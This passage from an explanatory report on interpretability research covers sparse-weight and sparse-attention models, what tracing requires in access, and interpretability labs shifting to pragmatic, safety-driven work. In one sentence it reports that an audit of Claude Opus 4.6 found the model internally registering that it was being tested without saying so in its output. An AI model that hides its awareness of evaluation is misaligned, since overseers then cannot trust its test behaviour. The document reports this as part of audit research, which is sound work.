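Another response is to change the model to make it easier to trace. Gao and colleagues trained transformers from scratch with most weights at zero, keeping only the largest entries of each matrix after every step. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* starts from an existing model and gives each query-key pair a gate that is open or closed. Further training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the loss close to its original value.

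| | Sparse weights | Sparse attention |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Small models trained on Python code | GPT-2 and OLMo-7B |
| What remains | As few as 1 in 1,000 weights | 0.22% of attention links in GPT-2, 0.44% in OLMo |
| Circuit size | About 16 times smaller | 1.4–4.5 times fewer heads, 5.4–97 times fewer links |
| Cost | 100–1,000 times the compute for the same ability | Loss rises from 3.48 to 3.50 and from 2.25 to 2.29 |
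| Main limit | Hard to scale past tens of millions of nonzero weights | Training sequences of only 64 and 512 tokens |

The weight-sparse models contain a readable example of K-composition. In one task, the model has to recall whether a variable called "current" holds a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the position where the code assigns its value. When the variable comes up again, a later head uses the name to find that position and copies the type from it. This is very close to the hypothesized circuit for the Space Needle, with a variable in place of the landmark and a type in place of the city. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, which was not the case in ordinary models.

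Sparse attention takes much less compute and works on larger models. On one copying prompt, explaining 90% of GPT-2's behavior took 61 heads before the extra training and 9 after. Sparse attention also cut the time needed to attribute a graph's edges to heads from hours to minutes. But these results come from a model trained on 512 tokens at a time, and they don't show whether so few links are enough for reading a 3,000-token passage.

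Since a trace of a modified model doesn't explain the original, Gao and colleagues also trained bridges, maps that translate activations between a sparse model and an ordinary one. When they changed a "quote type" signal in the sparse model and used a bridge to apply the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a string with the other kind of quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second test. These are early results on four-layer models, and the researchers think sparse models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities.

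Neither method replaces tracing a deployed model when someone must explain one of its answers. If sparse attention still works on long prompts, it could become useful to an organization that chooses its own model and is willing to retrain it.

### Access to weights and activations

Every trace described so far needs the model's activations, and most also need its weights. A user of a closed model sees only its text and perhaps some token probabilities. They can test whether the output depends on the context by swapping passages, deleting sentences and regenerating the reasoning. Only the developer, or someone the developer gives access to, can find the heads responsible.

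Tracing an open model instead is risky, because a list of retrieval heads doesn't carry over from one model family to another.

Even with open weights, ordinary serving software may not be enough, because fast attention code never stores the attention weights. Saving all of them for a 3,000-token prompt in Llama-3.1-8B would mean storing about 4.6 billion numbers. It is usually enough to save each head's row for the final position, about 3 million numbers in total, and then the rows for positions that the trace reaches.

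### Whether to pursue complete explanations

Two laboratories that developed many of these methods have moved away from trying to explain whole models. Lindsey says that Anthropic's team used to focus mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks and now favors work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Explaining a model completely has proved difficult, while the need to investigate misbehavior has grown. Those investigations often depend on identifying which contextual factors drove a model's decision, so context dependence is still relevant to the newer work.

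One newer tool translates activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this helped find cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention it. A description of the activation at "New" might reveal that the stream identifies the word as the Space Needle's city. It would not show which head wrote that information or whether the answer depended on it, and the training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions.

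Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). It now chooses problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on concrete tasks. Nanda explains the reasons in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders without learning whether they were useful. When it tested them on tasks, they were good at suggesting unexpected explanations, but they did worse than simple probes and steering vectors at detecting or changing a concept researchers could already name.

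The same division of labor makes sense for retrieval. Researchers can specify in advance that they want to test whether an answer depends on a passage, and they can test this by swapping the passage, without using features. Features are more useful when the swap gives a surprising result that nobody can explain.

Other researchers still want complete explanations. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early, and that most neurons are now understandable in models with up to trillions of parameters. Hilton (2026), in *AlgZoo*, asks for full explanations of tiny models. The largest model that Hilton's group at the Alignment Research Center believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The group made a substantial effort to explain a 432-parameter model and failed.

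These claims are compatible because Cammarata's is about describing individual parts, while Hilton's requires an account of how all the parts produce the output. A retrieval trace needs less than either, since it only has to identify the components that carried one fact on one prompt. Hilton's result is still a reason not to treat such a trace as an explanation of everything the model did with the passage.
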